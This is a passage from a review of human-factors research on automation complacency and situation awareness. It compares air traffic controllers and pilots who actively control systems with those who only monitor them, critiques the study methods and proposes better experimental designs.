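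Complacency is much harder to exclude, because people can be complacent about reasoning as well as about readings. Suppose the expert system chooses the highway, and a participant who trusts it reads all the gas figures but doesn't check whether the freeway would have broken the limit. She will do well on perception questions and badly on comprehension questions, as Endsley and Kiris found. She has processed the information passively because she trusted the system. On this account, complacency causes passive processing, so it is a mistake to argue for one by eliminating the other.

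Definitions of complacency make this overlap worse. The Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports from US aviation, defines it as "self-satisfaction, which may result in non-vigilance" based on an unjustified assumption that all is well. This definition includes both a belief about the system and the inattention that may follow from it, so evidence of inattention alone does not show that the operator held the belief.

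Attempts to measure complacency as a personal trait have run into a similar problem. Gawron describes an experiment by Prinzel and colleagues in which 40 students watched an automated system for failures while managing fuel and tracking a target by hand. Students who scored high on a questionnaire about their potential for complacency were worse at catching the failures. But they were also worse at the tracking, which was not automated, so trust in automation probably doesn't explain that part of the result. Complacency scores correlated at about 0.6 with proneness to boredom and at about 0.7 with everyday lapses such as missing road signs. The questionnaire may largely measure how easily people's attention slips, regardless of their attitude to automation.

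Feedback is a weaker rival explanation in a navigation task than in a cockpit, but the conditions still differed in what people had to read. People working manually had only the problem, while those with an expert system also had its advice or decision, and advice takes time and attention to absorb. In the 1993 study, people took an average of 14.7 seconds to decide when they saw the system's confidence as a percentage and 10.0 seconds when they saw it as high, medium or low. A control group that saw no confidence information took 12.9 seconds. None of the formats made people reliably more likely to choose the best option. Endsley and Kiris inferred that people were combining the system's advice with their own reasoning.

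That inference doesn't fit a simple link between automation and passive processing, because people who combine a recommendation with their own reasoning are processing it actively. An earlier experiment by Selcon, described in the 1993 report, suggests when they are likely to do this. Compared with seeing no probabilities, people decided faster when the expert system's probabilities clearly favored one option, but more slowly when the probabilities were close together. It seems that a clear recommendation let them stop thinking, while an ambiguous one gave them more to think about. An experimenter who uses only clear recommendations will therefore tend to overestimate how passive people become.

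People can also fail to understand what a system is doing because they have a poor idea of how it works. Slides from 2000 by Endsley's company, SA Technologies, list system complexity and poor mental models among the ways automation affects awareness, along with changes in workload and in the interface. The 1993 report cites a study by Hall in which people given a detailed description of an expert system's rules needed fewer queries to find out why it had reached a diagnosis. Lack of such knowledge might matter a great deal to a supervisor who has to say why the system rejected the freeway, though it would hardly stop a driver from comparing 4.2 gallons with four.

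### Why intact perception is ambiguous

Ruling out the rival explanations depends on perception having stayed intact. But two groups' perception scores can look alike because the questions were too easy to reveal a difference. If nearly everyone can recall a figure they read a few seconds ago, people who paid close attention and people who paid little will both score near the top, and the difference will appear only on harder questions, which comprehension questions usually are.

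Comprehension questions also magnify small losses of attention. Suppose, hypothetically, that people working by hand take in every fact on the screen, while people watching the expert system miss one fact in ten at random because their minds wander. The watchers will score 90 percent on questions about single facts. If a comprehension question requires three facts together, the chance that a watcher has all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. Even if both groups reason equally well, the gap between them is 10 points for perception and 27 for comprehension. A small experiment could easily detect the larger gap and miss the smaller one, and the experimenter would then report that automation had left perception intact.

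So mind wandering and mild inattention can both produce the pattern that seemed to rule them out. To exclude them, Endsley and Kiris would have needed to show that watchers misunderstood situations even when they knew every relevant fact. An experimenter can test this by scoring a comprehension question only for people who correctly answered all the perception questions it depends on. In the gas problem, that means scoring whether the driver could have taken the freeway only for people who remembered both the four-gallon limit and the freeway's 4.2 gallons. If watchers still did worse, they would have failed to put the facts together.

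Even with that result, researchers would still be inferring how people processed the information. The 1995 experiment varied how much control people had and measured what they knew and how fast they decided. It did not separately record whether anyone compared the routes, made a prediction or checked the system's choice. "Passive processing" is the proposed link between less control and poorer comprehension, and the evidence for it is inferred from those two things. Levels-of-processing theory faced the same difficulty when researchers inferred depth from memory. "Most likely responsible" is a fair way to state a best guess, but later writers who cite the experiment as showing that monitoring causes passive processing claim more than it can support.

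A later experiment by Endsley and David Kaber also complicates the passive-processing explanation. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), awareness was higher when the computer chose among the options in a fast-moving control task. If giving up a decision always made people process information passively, awareness should have fallen. Automation may have freed attention that people needed in the busier task but not in the route problems. In that case, the effect of automating a decision depends on what people do with the time it frees, and can't be predicted from the level of automation alone.

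### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better experiment would vary involvement and processing independently. The gas problem makes this fairly easy, because people can choose a road without thinking much, and can think about the choice without making it:

| | The person chooses the road | The expert system chooses the road |
|---|---|---|
| Has to weigh gas against time | Compares all three roads and picks the best | Predicts the system's choice and gives a reason before seeing it |
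| Does not have to weigh them | Follows a fixed rule, such as taking the road with the lowest gas figure | Watches the system choose |

If involvement protects comprehension, the two groups that choose a road should understand the problem better than the two that leave the choice to the system. If processing protects it, people who predict the system's choice should do about as well as people who choose after a full comparison, and people who follow the rule should do about as badly as people who only watch. If both matter, the people who compare and choose should do best. The usual experiment has only the top left and bottom right cells, so involvement and processing change together.

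The other explanations need their own controls. To keep feedback constant, all four groups should see the same figures for the same length of time. For complacency, the experimenter could tell some participants that the system is right 99 percent of the time and others 70 percent, while giving both the same advice. Comparing five-minute sessions with fifty-minute ones would reveal a vigilance decrement. Occasionally interrupting participants to ask what they were just thinking about would detect at least some mind wandering. Everyone should also solve a few problems by hand immediately before the failure, so that lack of practice alone could not explain slow decisions afterward.

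The experimenter would also need a measure of processing that doesn't depend on the comprehension scores. One option is to hide the figures on the screen and let people reveal them one at a time. Someone who reveals the gas limit and then all three gas figures is probably comparing the roads, while someone who reveals only the figures for the recommended road probably isn't. If what people revealed predicted who later understood the problem, including among people with the same level of control, the case for passive processing would no longer depend on ruling out the other explanations.

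People who have to predict the system's choice might do better simply because the request keeps them attentive. Researchers could test this by adding a group that reports one of the displayed gas figures at the same moments. This group would face the same interruptions and have to look at the same screen, but would have no reason to relate one figure to another. If its members understood the problem as well as the people making predictions, staying attentive would be enough, and the depth of their processing would matter less than Endsley and Kiris thought.

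## Air traffic controllers who direct traffic compared with those who watch it

An air traffic controller is responsible for a sector, a block of airspace that may hold a dozen or more aircraft at once. The radar display shows each aircraft as a symbol with a label, or data block, that gives details such as its call sign, altitude and speed. The controller accepts aircraft from neighboring sectors, tells pilots by radio when to climb, turn or change speed, and hands the aircraft on to the next sector. In the 1990s, American controllers of high-altitude traffic had to keep aircraft at least five miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically (2,000 feet at altitudes above 29,000 feet). A controller who let two aircraft break both limits at once committed an operational error, even if the aircraft were never close to colliding.

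Air traffic control is well suited to comparing acting with watching, because an experimenter can take away a controller's power to give instructions without changing what the display shows. A driver who gives up the steering wheel, by contrast, also loses the feel of the road.

The comparison became pressing in the mid-1990s because of "free flight", a proposal to let pilots choose their own routes and change them along the way. *Effect of Free Flight Conditions on Controller Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness* (Endsley, Mogford and colleagues, 1997) points out that the fixed air corridors take up only about 5 percent of the available airspace, so direct routes could save airlines time and fuel. Controllers would mostly watch, and would step in when they saw two aircraft getting too close. Pilots, rather than a computer, would take over the decisions, but the National Research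 Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) argues that losing authority and information may have similar implications for a controller in either case.

*Implications of Reduced Involvement in En Route Air Traffic Control* (Willems and Truitt, 1999) describes two opposing views on whether watching traffic instead of directing it harms controllers' performance. David Hopkin had argued that controllers need to interact with the traffic to remember and understand it. But several experiments that took away controllers' flight progress strips, the paper slips used to track each flight, suggested that people can think as well or better with less to do, because their workload falls. If the same were true of free flight, controllers who only monitor should have the greatest advantage in busy traffic, when they have the least attention to spare.

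### Control and monitoring in light and busy traffic

Willems and Truitt tested this with sixteen fully qualified controllers from twelve US control centers. The sector was fictional, so each controller first practiced on it for four forty-minute sessions. Each then worked four half-hour scenarios, controlling traffic in two and monitoring it in the other two. In each role, one scenario had light traffic, with an aircraft entering about every two minutes, and the other had busy traffic, with one entering about every minute.

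In the control scenarios, the controllers directed traffic as they would at work, while staff played the pilots. In the monitoring scenarios, the aircraft followed their own flight plans, avoided each other and passed automatically from sector to sector. Willems and Truitt told participants only to monitor the traffic, and deliberately kept the instruction vague to see what the controllers would do.

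The controllers received nine phone calls in each scenario. Three were routine, such as a notice that an airport had closed a runway for mowing. The other six were live-probe questions, which the controllers answered with their displays still visible. Three of these were about the present ("Which is at a higher altitude, US Air 153 or Delta 1676?") and three were about the future, such as which of two aircraft would reach a navigation beacon first. At the end of each scenario, the controllers saw the radar symbols in their final positions, with all the data blocks piled at the bottom of the screen, and had to match each data block to its aircraft.

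| Average | Controlling light traffic | Controlling busy traffic | Monitoring light traffic | Monitoring busy traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer about the present | 3.2 s | 3.0 s | 2.7 s | 6.2 s |
| Time to answer about the future | 3.8 s | 4.2 s | 4.2 s | 3.8 s |
| Data blocks put back correctly | 64% | 43% | 52% | 37% |
| Workload, rated during the scenario (1–10) | 3.9 | 6.4 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
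| Overall awareness, rated afterward (1–10) | 7.3 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 7.4 |

When controllers monitored busy traffic, they took about twice as long to answer questions about the present as they did in any other condition. In light traffic, they answered about as quickly whether monitoring or controlling. Neither traffic level nor role reliably changed how long they took to answer questions about the future. They put back more data blocks after controlling than after monitoring, in both light and busy traffic.

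When monitoring busy traffic, the controllers were slow to answer live probes because they had to find or work out the information, not because they were too busy. They rated their workload at only 3 out of 10 when monitoring this traffic, compared with more than 6 when controlling it. They also picked up the phone sooner when monitoring.

Monitors had trouble with questions about which aircraft was higher or faster, which mostly require finding two data blocks and comparing two numbers. Research on memory suggests that people who plan their own actions think ahead more, so monitors would be expected to have the most trouble with questions about the future. The results also differ from those of the 1995 navigation experiment, in which automation reduced comprehension but had little effect on perception. Perhaps everyone had to work out the answers about the future on the spot, so nobody had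 an advantage on those questions, but people who had been directing the traffic already knew where on the screen to look for a particular flight.

The questions themselves may also explain the difference. Each of the four conditions had its own traffic and its own questions, and each scenario had only three questions about the present, so one awkward question could have raised the average a lot. If two questions took three seconds each and the third took 12.6, the average would be 6.2. Willems and Truitt's statistical test also treated the 48 answers in each condition as separate observations, although they came from sixteen people. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so the difference looks more certain than it is. To rule out an effect of the questions, the researchers would have needed to have some controllers direct the same traffic that others monitored, and ask both groups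 the same questions.

### Controllers who did not notice their own loss

The controllers rated their overall awareness highest, at an average of 7.4 out of 10, after monitoring busy traffic. In that condition, they answered questions about the present most slowly and put back the fewest data blocks. The pattern in the ratings missed the strict statistical threshold that Willems and Truitt had set for testing several ratings at once, so it doesn't establish that monitoring made controllers feel better informed. Willems and Truitt conclude more cautiously that controllers did not perceive any loss of awareness.

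The controllers noticed that busier traffic made it harder to keep track of aircraft, but not that monitoring did too. On average, they rated themselves lower in busy scenarios for knowing where aircraft were, where they would be and which might come too close, so they were not just giving themselves the same flattering score each time.

One reason may be that people judge their awareness partly by how hard they are working. Someone struggling to keep up can easily tell that they may have missed something, but the monitors were not struggling. Another may be that directing traffic exposes mistakes. A controller who wrongly believes that a flight is at 31,000 feet will probably find out when giving it the next instruction, while someone who is only watching can hold the same false belief for half an hour. Willems and Truitt did not test either idea, but they warn that monitoring could give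 controllers a false sense of good awareness.

Endsley and colleagues found a similar gap in how controllers judged their performance. Ten controllers worked under versions of free flight that gave pilots increasing freedom. Supervisors from their own control center rated them lower when pilots could change course without permission. The controllers rated themselves about the same throughout, and their ratings had almost no correlation with the supervisors' (0.08).

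The supervisors may have been wrong, since they could see which version of free flight they were watching and may have expected it to go badly. Neither their ratings nor the controllers' ratings predicted how many times aircraft came too close to each other. Willems and Truitt's evidence is better in this respect, because they compared the controllers' opinions with timed answers and a memory test.

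### Traffic that nobody could change

The controllers who monitored traffic in Willems and Truitt's study watched a recording of traffic that an experienced controller had already directed, and they had no pilots to instruct by radio. This kept the monitoring condition simple but made it quite unlike free flight, in which a controller watches so that they can step in.

Willems and Truitt give two explanations for the poorer recall after monitoring. Taking part may have led controllers to process the traffic more deeply, or the monitors may have lacked the motivation to make elaborate plans because they knew the pilots would follow them only by chance. Both could be true, since someone with no reason to plan may process information less deeply. But they differ on how much the power to intervene would help people who supervise real systems. If monitors stop planning because their plans are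 useless, that power might restore much of what they lost, even if they seldom used it. It would help much less if controllers have to issue the instructions themselves to process the traffic deeply.

Unlike supervisors, the monitors in Willems and Truitt's experiment could not intervene, so the results apply more to spectators than to supervisors. The experiment probably overestimates the harm of monitoring for someone who expects to take over, because experiments by Koriat and colleagues suggested that people remember instructions better when they expect to carry them out.

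Willems and Truitt also recorded where the controllers looked, which might have shown more directly how they were processing the display. They calculated how well each thing a controller looked at predicted the next. In busy traffic, controllers' eyes moved less predictably when they were in control than when they were monitoring. Willems and Truitt suspect that people in control look wherever their goals require, while people who are monitoring let events on the screen guide their eyes. But busier traffic also made scanning less predictable when controllers were only monitoring and had no instructions to plan, so the effect may be partly a response to having more aircraft to look at.

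Willems and Truitt's evidence on the length of each look is even harder to use. They treat longer looks as a sign of more thought, and argue that controllers thought more about what they saw when they were in control. Their measurements for the map and the data-entry panel fit this argument. But on the radar display, which showed the aircraft, controllers looked at things for longer when monitoring. By the same reasoning, controllers would have been thinking more about each aircraft when they were not directing it, though a long look could equally mean that a controller's mind had wandered.

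### Remembering positions and call signs

Rantanen (1993), in *The Effect of Active and Passive Control*, expected people who controlled traffic to remember it better. Most participants were university students learning air traffic control, and some were qualified controllers. In one experiment they directed arriving and departing aircraft by hand, and in the other they monitored a highly automated version. He interrupted both scenarios and asked participants to recall the traffic.

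This design could make monitoring look less harmful than it is. The automated scenario used standard arrival and departure routes, so anyone who knew the routes could have guessed roughly where an aircraft would be.

Scoring recall by average position error can also hide what people forgot, because the average includes only the aircraft they placed on the map. Suppose there are ten aircraft. One person places six of them, each four miles from its true position, and forgets the rest. Another places the same six just as accurately and the other four each eight miles off. The second person remembered more but has an average error of 5.6 miles, compared with four for the first. The average therefore means little without the number of aircraft each person placed.

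Willems and Truitt avoided this problem in their memory test by supplying the aircraft's positions and telling controllers to guess if they weren't sure, so nobody could improve a score by leaving out the difficult aircraft. But the test measured only whether controllers knew which flight was which, not whether they remembered where the aircraft were. Directing aircraft may mainly help people remember the aircraft's identities.

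Some of the recall advantage after active control may come from using the call signs repeatedly rather than from understanding the traffic better. A controller has to address each flight by its call sign to give it an instruction, and hears the pilot repeat the call sign. The monitors had no radio conversations. Researchers could check this explanation by having monitors read the same instructions aloud from a script. If the monitors then remembered the call signs as well as the controllers did, the recall test would be weak evidence about depth of processing.

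### Free flight and unpredictable traffic

Endsley and colleagues gave their ten controllers more power than Willems and Truitt's monitors had. The controllers came from the Jacksonville control center and worked with a simulation of one of its sectors. Staff playing the pilots asked for or made between 13 and 18 changes of course or altitude in each scenario, mostly to avoid storms and turbulence. The rules for doing so differed among four conditions:

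| Condition | Route | What pilots did to change course or altitude |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Customary airways | Asked permission |
| Direct routes | Straight toward the destination | Asked permission |
| Changes with notice | Straight toward the destination | Told the controller as they made the change |
| Changes without notice | Straight toward the destination | Made the change and explained only if asked |

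Controllers could overrule the pilots in the last two conditions if safety required it. Each controller worked two scenarios under each set of rules. The researchers froze each scenario four times, hid the display, and asked the controller about the traffic.

Controllers knew less about the traffic under free flight. When pilots could make changes without permission, controllers located fewer of the aircraft in the sector than in the baseline condition. In all three free-flight conditions, they were worse at saying which sector an aircraft would enter next. Their workload also rose, whereas Willems and Truitt found that workload fell with monitoring. Thirteen operational errors occurred in the eighty scenarios, seven of them in the twenty scenarios in which pilots gave no notice. The difference between conditions was not statistically reliable (p = 0.08), but with so few errors, only a very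 large difference would have been.

Endsley and colleagues link these results to the out-of-the-loop problem, and suggest that controllers lose awareness when they watch traffic instead of making their own plans for it. But the controllers in their study still actively directed traffic under free flight. They issued about as many heading and altitude changes as in the baseline condition, and talked to pilots about as much. They gave fewer speed instructions, but controllers mainly use those to space aircraft following one another along an airway, which happens less often when there are no airways to follow.

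The direct-routes condition is the strongest evidence against passivity as the main explanation. Only the routes differed from the baseline condition. Pilots still needed permission for every change, so controllers had all their usual authority. But controllers located fewer of the aircraft under their control than in the baseline, and were worse at saying which ones the weather would affect and where aircraft would go next. A controller who knows the airways can tell a lot about an aircraft's future path from its position on one of them, but can't use that knowledge when aircraft fly direct routes.

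Endsley and colleagues consider lower predictability the simplest explanation, because it would account for both the higher workload and the poorer awareness. Some of their controllers dealt with it by asking pilots what they intended to do as soon as the aircraft entered the sector, which gave the controllers something to base their predictions on. These controllers were processing the traffic very actively but still lacked information they used to get from the airways.

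Endsley and colleagues' experiment can't support Willems and Truitt's finding about monitoring because it tested a different change. It made the traffic harder to predict but left controllers with their work, whereas Willems and Truitt took away the work and kept the traffic orderly. Real free flight would take away some of the controllers' work and also make the traffic somewhat harder to predict.

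### Finding a conflict without a prompt

In 2001, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman reported a direct test of conflict detection, the task that matters most in free flight. Eighteen controllers worked with moderate or high levels of simulated free-flight traffic, under active control or passive monitoring. The researchers measured how accurately and how early the controllers detected potential conflicts between aircraft. Controllers performed worse when they monitored passively and when traffic was high. Metzger and Parasuraman concluded that controllers should keep authority for separating aircraft.

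At first this seems inconsistent with Willems and Truitt's results. Detecting a conflict means predicting that two aircraft will come too close, and the controllers who only watched traffic in their study were no slower to answer questions about the future than those who directed it. Some of those questions asked whether two aircraft would come into conflict.

The explanation may be that the question identifies which aircraft to compare. Someone who hears "Will these two aircraft be in conflict?" only has to judge that pair. Without the question, a controller has to pick the pair out from all the others. Ten aircraft make 45 possible pairs and twenty make 190, which is too many to compare carefully, so the controller needs some idea of which ones might be a problem. Controllers who are planning their own instructions have to consider what each aircraft might run into. Monitors may be just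 as good at judging a pair once they think to compare it, but less likely to think of it. If so, live probes will tend to underestimate what people lose by monitoring.

Controllers who only monitored traffic might also have reported conflicts later because they wanted to be more certain. When pilots are responsible for separation, a controller can reasonably give them a chance to solve the problem before reporting it. Later reports would then reflect a different view of the job as well as a poorer understanding of the traffic.

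*Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload* (Endsley and Rodgers, 1997) provides some evidence of what controllers retain when they can only watch. Twenty controllers from the Atlanta control center saw re-creations of fourteen real operational errors, made from the original radar data and synchronized with the voice recordings. Each re-creation covered the ten minutes before the error. Endsley and Rodgers stopped it two minutes before the error and again when the error occurred, and gave the controllers a blank map of the sector to fill in.

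| What controllers had to report | Correct |
|---|---|
| Aircraft present | 67% |
| For aircraft they reported: altitude | 60% |
| For aircraft they reported: number in the call sign | 38% |
| For aircraft they reported: speed | 28% |
| Aircraft that had not yet completed an instruction | 23% |
| Pairs that had come too close or soon would | 86% |

The controllers had forgotten a third of the aircraft and most of the speeds, but they identified nearly all the pairs that were too close or soon would be. They seem to have given up details to keep track of what mattered. However, Endsley and Rodgers did not penalize controllers for naming pairs that were in no danger, so a controller who named every nearby pair would have scored well. They also asked directly for the dangerous pairs, which again told the controllers what to look for. Nobody in this experiment controlled the same traffic, so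 the low scores for speed and call signs may be normal for controllers rather than a result of watching.

It is also uncertain how much each kind of knowledge matters. Durso and colleagues tested twelve instructors, all of whom were directing traffic, and an expert observer rated their work. Instructors who better understood either the present or the future tended to get better ratings, after allowing for workload. But only knowledge of the future was associated with leaving fewer control actions unfinished. Durso and colleagues suggest that controllers who concentrate too much on the present may neglect what is coming.

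If that is right, Willems and Truitt's monitors may have lost the less valuable kind of knowledge. But the number of unfinished actions measures how efficiently someone directs traffic, which a monitor isn't doing. A monitor has to notice a problem and then take over, perhaps within a minute or two, and needs to know which aircraft is higher before telling either to climb. A three-second delay in answering one such question is not dangerous in itself, but a person who takes over in busy traffic has to answer many in a row.

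### The effect of traffic load

Busier traffic worsened controllers' memory, whether they were directing it or watching it. In Willems and Truitt's experiment, the share of data blocks that controllers put back correctly fell by 21 percentage points when they were in control and by 15 when they were monitoring. Among the watchers in Endsley and Rodgers's study, the number of aircraft accounted for about a third of the variation in the share of aircraft they reported. As traffic increased, they also became less accurate about altitude, speed, heading and call signs, but not about which aircraft were too close together.

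The evidence that load makes monitoring more harmful is much weaker. It comes from how long Willems and Truitt's controllers took to answer questions about the present. Response times doubled in busy traffic for controllers who were monitoring and stayed the same for those in control. The memory test did not show this pattern. Monitoring lowered the share of data blocks that controllers put back by 12 percentage points in light traffic but only 6 in busy traffic, and Willems and Truitt found no reliable sign that the size of the loss depended on load. Metzger and Parasuraman found that monitoring and high traffic each made conflict detection worse, but that does not by itself mean that their combined effect was greater than the sum of the two.

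Even controllers who were actively directing traffic were less aware when it was busy. In Willems and Truitt's study, expert observers rated these controllers' awareness at 5.3 on an eight-point scale in light traffic and 4.0 in busy traffic. Ratings for planning ahead fell from 6.3 to 4.7. The controllers answered questions about the present just as quickly in both conditions, so those response times alone did not show the change.

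These experiments count against the hope that monitoring would help controllers by freeing their attention. That benefit should have been largest in busy traffic, where the controllers who only monitored in Willems and Truitt's experiment reported less than half the workload of those directing traffic. Yet the monitoring controllers answered questions about the present more slowly, had poorer recall and showed no reliable advantage on questions about the future, so having spare attention evidently did not lead them to spend it on the traffic.

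The amount of traffic used to test a new monitoring job could decide the result. In Willems and Truitt's study, when an aircraft arrived every two minutes, controllers who only monitored answered every kind of question about as quickly as those in control, and said that they had little to do. A trial that used only that traffic level, with the same questions and ratings, would have found no problem with monitoring.

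## Pilots and drivers who steer compared with those who watch

An air traffic controller who tells a pilot to turn has to wait for the radar to show the result. A pilot flying by hand moves the controls, feels and sees the aircraft respond almost at once, and moves them again. The pilot expects a certain response to each movement, so a different response is evidence that something has changed. Someone who only watches the aircraft gets this evidence in a much weaker form, or not at all.

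### How steering reveals a change in the system

Researchers usually study this with a tracking task, in which a person uses a stick to keep a cursor on a moving target. In *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection* (Wickens and Kessel, 1977), the stick partly controlled the cursor's speed and partly its acceleration. Ignoring scaling, if the cursor starts at rest and the person holds the stick at position u, the cursor's speed after t seconds is (1 − a) × u + a × u × t. The constant a was normally 0.3 but jumped to 0.9 in a simulated failure, so that the stick mostly controlled acceleration.

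Suppose that someone pushes the stick one unit to the right, holds it there for a second, and then centers it:

| | Normal (a = 0.3) | After the failure (a = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Speed as the push begins | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Distance covered after half a second | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Distance covered after one second | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Speed after centering the stick | 0.3 | 0.9 |

After the failure, a person used to the old behavior expects the cursor to move at once, but at first it hardly moves. When they center the stick, it coasts three times as fast as they expect, and they have to push the other way to stop it.

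Someone watching an autopilot do the same task may see the cursor overshoot the target, but they don't know exactly what command the autopilot gave. Wickens and Kessel also added a random disturbance that pushed the cursor around, so to the watcher an overshoot could come from the disturbance, an ordinary correction or a failure.

Steering can also hide a failure. Once a person learns to push back early, the cursor's error on the screen soon shrinks to normal, and the only remaining sign of the failure is that their hand is moving differently. Wickens and Kessel cite research suggesting that people are less sensitive to what they feel in their limbs when it conflicts with what they see. McDonnell had earlier noticed people adapting to a change without detecting it.

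People who steer process information actively, but their predictions may rely mostly on practiced movement, with little conscious thought. Good detection in a tracking task is therefore not necessarily a sign of deep processing.

### Detecting a change in how the system responds

In an experiment Young published in 1969, people who watched a tracking task took two to five times as long to detect changes in the system as people who controlled it. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the watchers, because they were watching another person's tracking, and the error on their screen shrank when that person adapted to the change.

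Ephrath and Young (1981), in *Monitoring vs. Man-in-the-Loop Detection of Aircraft Control Failures*, compared people who had control, people who only watched, and people who moved the stick and believed they were in control while the screen replayed someone else's tracking. Van den Eijkel (2023) summarizes the results in *Pilot Detection of Masked Hazards and Failures in Manual and Automated Flight*. People with real control detected the change in about a second, those with the false stick took about 50 percent longer, and those who only watched took three to five times as long. In a similar experiment, however, the screen switched to a recording two seconds before the change, and people with the false stick were then about as slow as the watchers. So it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from trying to control something and how much from seeing the results of one's own movements.

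Wickens and Kessel gave the watchers a fairer test by replacing the other person with an autopilot tuned to track about as accurately as each participant. The autopilot did not adapt when the system changed, so the error stayed visible. Five students in flight training took turns steering and monitoring, and pressed a trigger when they detected a change. If they didn't press it within six seconds, the system returned to normal.

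All five detected failures faster when steering, but they also missed more of them. When they had no other task, they detected about 48 percent of the failures while steering and about 69 percent while monitoring. They gave somewhat fewer false alarms while steering, so Wickens and Kessel describe the loss of accuracy as slight. Still, the average detection time leaves out missed failures, so a person who catches only the failures that show up quickly will have a fast average.

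When people were steering, their chance of having detected a failure rose steeply for the first second or so and then more slowly, whereas it rose steadily when they were monitoring. Wickens and Kessel infer from this timing that people who were steering briefly had extra evidence from changes in their own movements. Once they had adapted, they had less error left to see than the monitors did.

The results were clearer when different people did the two jobs. In *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens assigned eighteen students to groups that either steered or monitored for three days. The students who steered were faster and more accurate. On a score that combined speed and accuracy, their advantage was about five times as large as in the earlier experiment. The monitors did about as well as before, so the increase came entirely from better detection by those who steered. Kessel and Wickens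 suspect that people who had alternated between the jobs relied too much on the visual cues they had learned while monitoring.

Kessel and Wickens first attributed the advantage of steering to proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are and how they are moving. Gawron (2019), in *Is Something Wrong?*, describes a follow-up in which Kessel and Wickens compared a stick that resisted the hand with one that moved freely. People detected failures just as well with the free stick, though it gave them less to feel. This is evidence against force on the hand as the important cue, but the comparison between command and response could still explain the advantage, since people with a free stick still know what they told the cursor to do.

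Gawron also describes experiments in which Wickens and Kessel added a second task. Mental arithmetic made people who were watching worse at detecting failures, but a second tracking task did not. People who were steering had more trouble with the second tracking task. People who watch seem to detect failures mainly by looking and thinking, while people who steer seem to detect them partly through the processes that guide their movements. If so, some of the advantage of steering has little to do with thinking harder about the system.

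### Practice at controlling and later monitoring

In *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (1982), Kessel and Wickens had the students who had steered for three days switch to monitoring the autopilot. These students detected failures better than people who were monitoring for the first time. Another group, which kept monitoring after its first three days, showed no such improvement, so familiarity with the experiment probably doesn't explain the benefit. Students who switched from monitoring to steering had a small advantage on their first day, but it disappeared by the second.

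This is better evidence that the controllers gained understanding than their advantage while steering. The former controllers no longer had a stick, so they could not have been relying on its feel. They must have learned something about how the cursor behaved that they could use while only watching. Bainbridge made a similar point about plant operators. But each group had only six students, and Kessel and Wickens tested them within days, so an airline can't use the experiment to judge how long the benefit of hand-flying lasts.

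### Failures that monitors detected sooner

Ephrath and Curry (1977), in *Detection by pilots of system failures during instrument landings*, found the opposite, that pilots detected a failure faster when the autopilot was controlling the affected direction than when they were flying it by hand. Fifteen professional pilots landed a simulated airliner without being able to see the ground. The autopilot controlled the aircraft's sideways path, its vertical path, both or neither, and the pilots flew the rest by hand. In some landings, the guidance failed and slowly led the aircraft off course. The pilots missed these failures only in a direction they were flying by hand.

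Steering may have slowed detection partly by taking up attention that the pilots needed for checking the instruments. Their workload was lowest when they only monitored, and according to Gawron, stronger winds both raised workload and slowed detection. But Ephrath and Curry tried to separate the two influences and concluded that who was flying mattered more than workload. If lack of attention were the whole explanation, detection times should have risen steadily with workload, and they did not.

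The kind of failure probably mattered too. Pilots flying by hand were following a flight director, a marker on the main instrument that shows how to position the aircraft to stay on course. When the flight director was wrong, a pilot who followed it perfectly flew off course and could see the error only on other displays. As Wickens and Kessel point out, flying by hand gave no extra clue because the aircraft responded to the controls as it always had. The slow drift was also hard to see. After 100 seconds, the aircraft was only about 1.25 degrees to one side of its course.

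Fuld, Liu and Wickens (1987), in *The Impact of Automation on Error Detection*, found a similar advantage for monitoring in a decision-making task. Nine people had to detect identical errors in a manual and an automatic mode. They were better at telling errors from correct decisions in the automatic mode, and reported less workload. They were also more reluctant to report errors in the manual mode.

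William Rouse proposed a rule in 1981 that fits most of these results. Controlling a system helps people detect failures if it gives them useful cues and leaves them enough attention to use them, but otherwise it only adds work. Young's participants had the cue and a simple task, while Ephrath and Curry's pilots had a demanding task and no cue. Because the experiments differed in both cue and workload, comparing them can't show which mattered more.

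People with attention to spare do not necessarily use it, however. Gawron summarizes an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while also dealing with an engine task. They detected 70 percent of engine malfunctions when they did the engine task by hand, but fewer than 40 percent when it was automated. The automation must have left them with less to do, but like the air traffic controllers who monitored busy traffic, they did not use the time it saved for watching.

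### Failures that an autopilot hides

An autopilot can hide a failure by correcting its effects, as it did on the 747 over the Pacific. Van den Eijkel tested the size of this effect on twenty airline pilots in a moving simulator of a small twin-engine aircraft. Each pilot faced an engine failure and a gradual build-up of ice, once while flying by hand and once on autopilot. The pilots believed they were judging the simulator's realism. They talked as if to a co-pilot, so van den Eijkel could record when they first mentioned a problem.

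The pilots took about 20 seconds to notice the engine failure, whether they were flying by hand or on autopilot. On autopilot, most noticed it when the engine's pressure reading fell. When flying by hand, most noticed it from the aircraft's movement or their own need to correct that movement. Steering gave them a different cue but didn't help them notice sooner, because the display already showed the problem.

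The display did not show the ice, which made the nose rise. The autopilot countered this by slowly pushing the control column forward. Pilots noticed the problem after an average of 70 seconds when flying by hand and 78 seconds on autopilot, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). In the published version of the experiment, van den Eijkel et al. (2025) conclude that flying by hand does not necessarily help pilots detect problems that the display doesn't show. But with only twenty pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a real advantage of several seconds.

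Some pilots did much worse on autopilot than the averages suggest. Eight of the twenty noticed nothing until the column had reached its limit, after 92 seconds, and the aircraft had begun to pitch up out of control. Eleven of the thirteen pilots who rested their hands on the column noticed the problem in time, compared with one of the seven who did not. The pilots chose for themselves whether to touch the column, and the more watchful ones may have been the ones who did, which could explain some of the difference. Touching the column can also help only if it moves with the autopilot's commands, and on some aircraft it doesn't.

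Every pilot who flew by hand noticed the effect of the ice because they repeatedly had to trim the nose down, but only six of the twenty named ice as a plausible cause. Others suspected a jammed elevator, a trim fault or a shift in the aircraft's weight, any of which could make the nose keep rising. A pilot who feels a difference between command and response knows that something is wrong but still has to work out what it is. Most of these experiments measure detection time, which does not show whether the operator identified the cause.

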